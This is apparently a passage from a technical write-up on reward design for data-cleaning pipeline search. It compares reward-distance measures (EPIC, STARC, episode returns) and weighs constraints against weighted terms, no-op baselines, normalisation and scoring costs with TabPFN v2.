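Two reward functions can differ yet lead to the same behaviour. One might reward the final result, and the other might add bonuses for progress that cancel out over an episode, a technique called potential shaping. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) introduced a distance, EPIC, that ignores such differences. It removes the shaping, then computes the correlation ρ between the two rewards over a sample of transitions (a state, an action and the next state). The distance is √((1 − ρ)/2), which is 0 for equivalent rewards and 1 for opposite ones. A small distance between a proxy and the true reward limits how much an agent can lose by optimising the proxy, provided the sample covers the transitions that matter.

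Using EPIC here would require a true reward for intermediate tables as well as finished ones, so a model would have to score each of them. EPIC's averages also cover impossible transitions, such as an imputer turning a scaled table back into the raw one. With 112 tables and seven operations, each dataset has 87,808 combinations of starting table, operation and resulting table. Only 111 of these are possible in the basic pipelines, because each non-empty pipeline adds one step to a shorter one. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos, 2025) shows that EPIC becomes unreliable when the sample includes few of the transitions, and proposes a version designed for that case.

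*STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) defines a family of distances with stronger guarantees. A STARC distance is zero exactly when two rewards rank all policies the same way, and it gives both upper and lower bounds on the worst-case loss. In small random environments, its correlation with the actual loss was 0.856, compared with 0.778 for EPIC. It can also handle a reward under which all policies score equally, for which EPIC's correlation is undefined. However, using it requires an estimate of the long-run value of each state, which Nyanhongo and colleagues consider too close to the work of training an agent.

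When a search scores only finished pipelines, the designer can use a simpler measure that Gleave and colleagues included as a baseline. It applies the same distance formula to the total rewards of whole episodes. Its main weakness, that shaping can distort it when episodes start from different states, doesn't apply here because every pipeline for a dataset starts from the same dirty table. For the five invented pipelines, the distance from held-out accuracy is 0.66 for the saturating reward and 0.20 for the discriminating one.

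All these measures depend on which behaviours the designer samples. Gleave and colleagues built a maze reward called Mirage, identical to the true reward except for a larger prize at a false goal. On transitions from random movement, which rarely reached the false goal, Mirage's distance from the true reward was only 0.017. A reward learned from data was farther away, at 0.036. But agents trained on the learned reward scored −5.5 on the true reward, close to the −5.2 of agents trained on the true reward, while those trained on Mirage scored −30.4. When the sample mixed random and expert movement, Mirage's distance rose to 0.397. A random sample of 20 of the 112 pipelines has only an 18% chance of including any particular exploit, so a designer should always add the extreme pipelines to the sample.

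### Constraints or weighted terms?

A weighted reward lets a gain in accuracy offset lost rows. A constraint, such as a 95% retention floor, excludes any pipeline that violates it, and the rest are ranked by performance. Checking the constraint requires only a count of rows or cells. But a retention floor excludes a pipeline that keeps 94.9% of rows while applying no penalty to one that keeps 95.1%. A cap on missing cells would also exclude the no-op even when TabPFN v2 predicts best from the incomplete table, so a cap makes more sense for a model that cannot accept missing values.

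It is safer to maximise held-out performance and use structural measures as limits than to do the reverse. Berti-Equille's stated ideal is to minimise the distance to TabPFN v2's prior while keeping accuracy above a threshold. Because the available operations tend to move tables away from the prior, this objective would usually select the no-op whenever the dirty table already meets the threshold, even if cleaning would raise accuracy further. *GRACE-DS* combines weights for ordinary faults with a reward of zero for leakage.

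### Gains over no-op or absolute scores?

Subtracting the no-op's score from every pipeline's score makes a trivial reward easier to spot. Under R6, the no-op has a gain of 0 and no pipeline has a positive gain, so the reward never ranks cleaning above doing nothing. The subtraction doesn't fix the reward, because it leaves the order of the pipelines unchanged. The only extra work is one evaluation of the no-op per dataset.

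Dividing the gain by the largest possible gain, as *GRACE-DS* does, makes datasets easier to compare but can magnify noise. If the best pipeline beats the no-op by only 0.002, an error of 0.001 in accuracy shifts the result by half the scale. Requiring a minimum gain before accepting any cleaning is safer on small tables, because with 31 validation rows, one extra correct prediction raises accuracy by 3.2 percentage points.

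To save time, a designer can score all the pipelines with a random forest and then score only the best few with TabPFN v2. Based on L2C-TFM's timings at 1,000 rows, the forest would take about 9 seconds to score 112 pipelines, and TabPFN v2 would take about two minutes to score the top five and the no-op, compared with 38 minutes for all 112. The saving shrinks on larger tables, because the forest slows down while the TabPFN v2 score, which uses at most 512 rows, takes about as long as before. The shortlist could also omit the pipeline that TabPFN v2 would score highest, since rewards based on the two models usually selected different pipelines.
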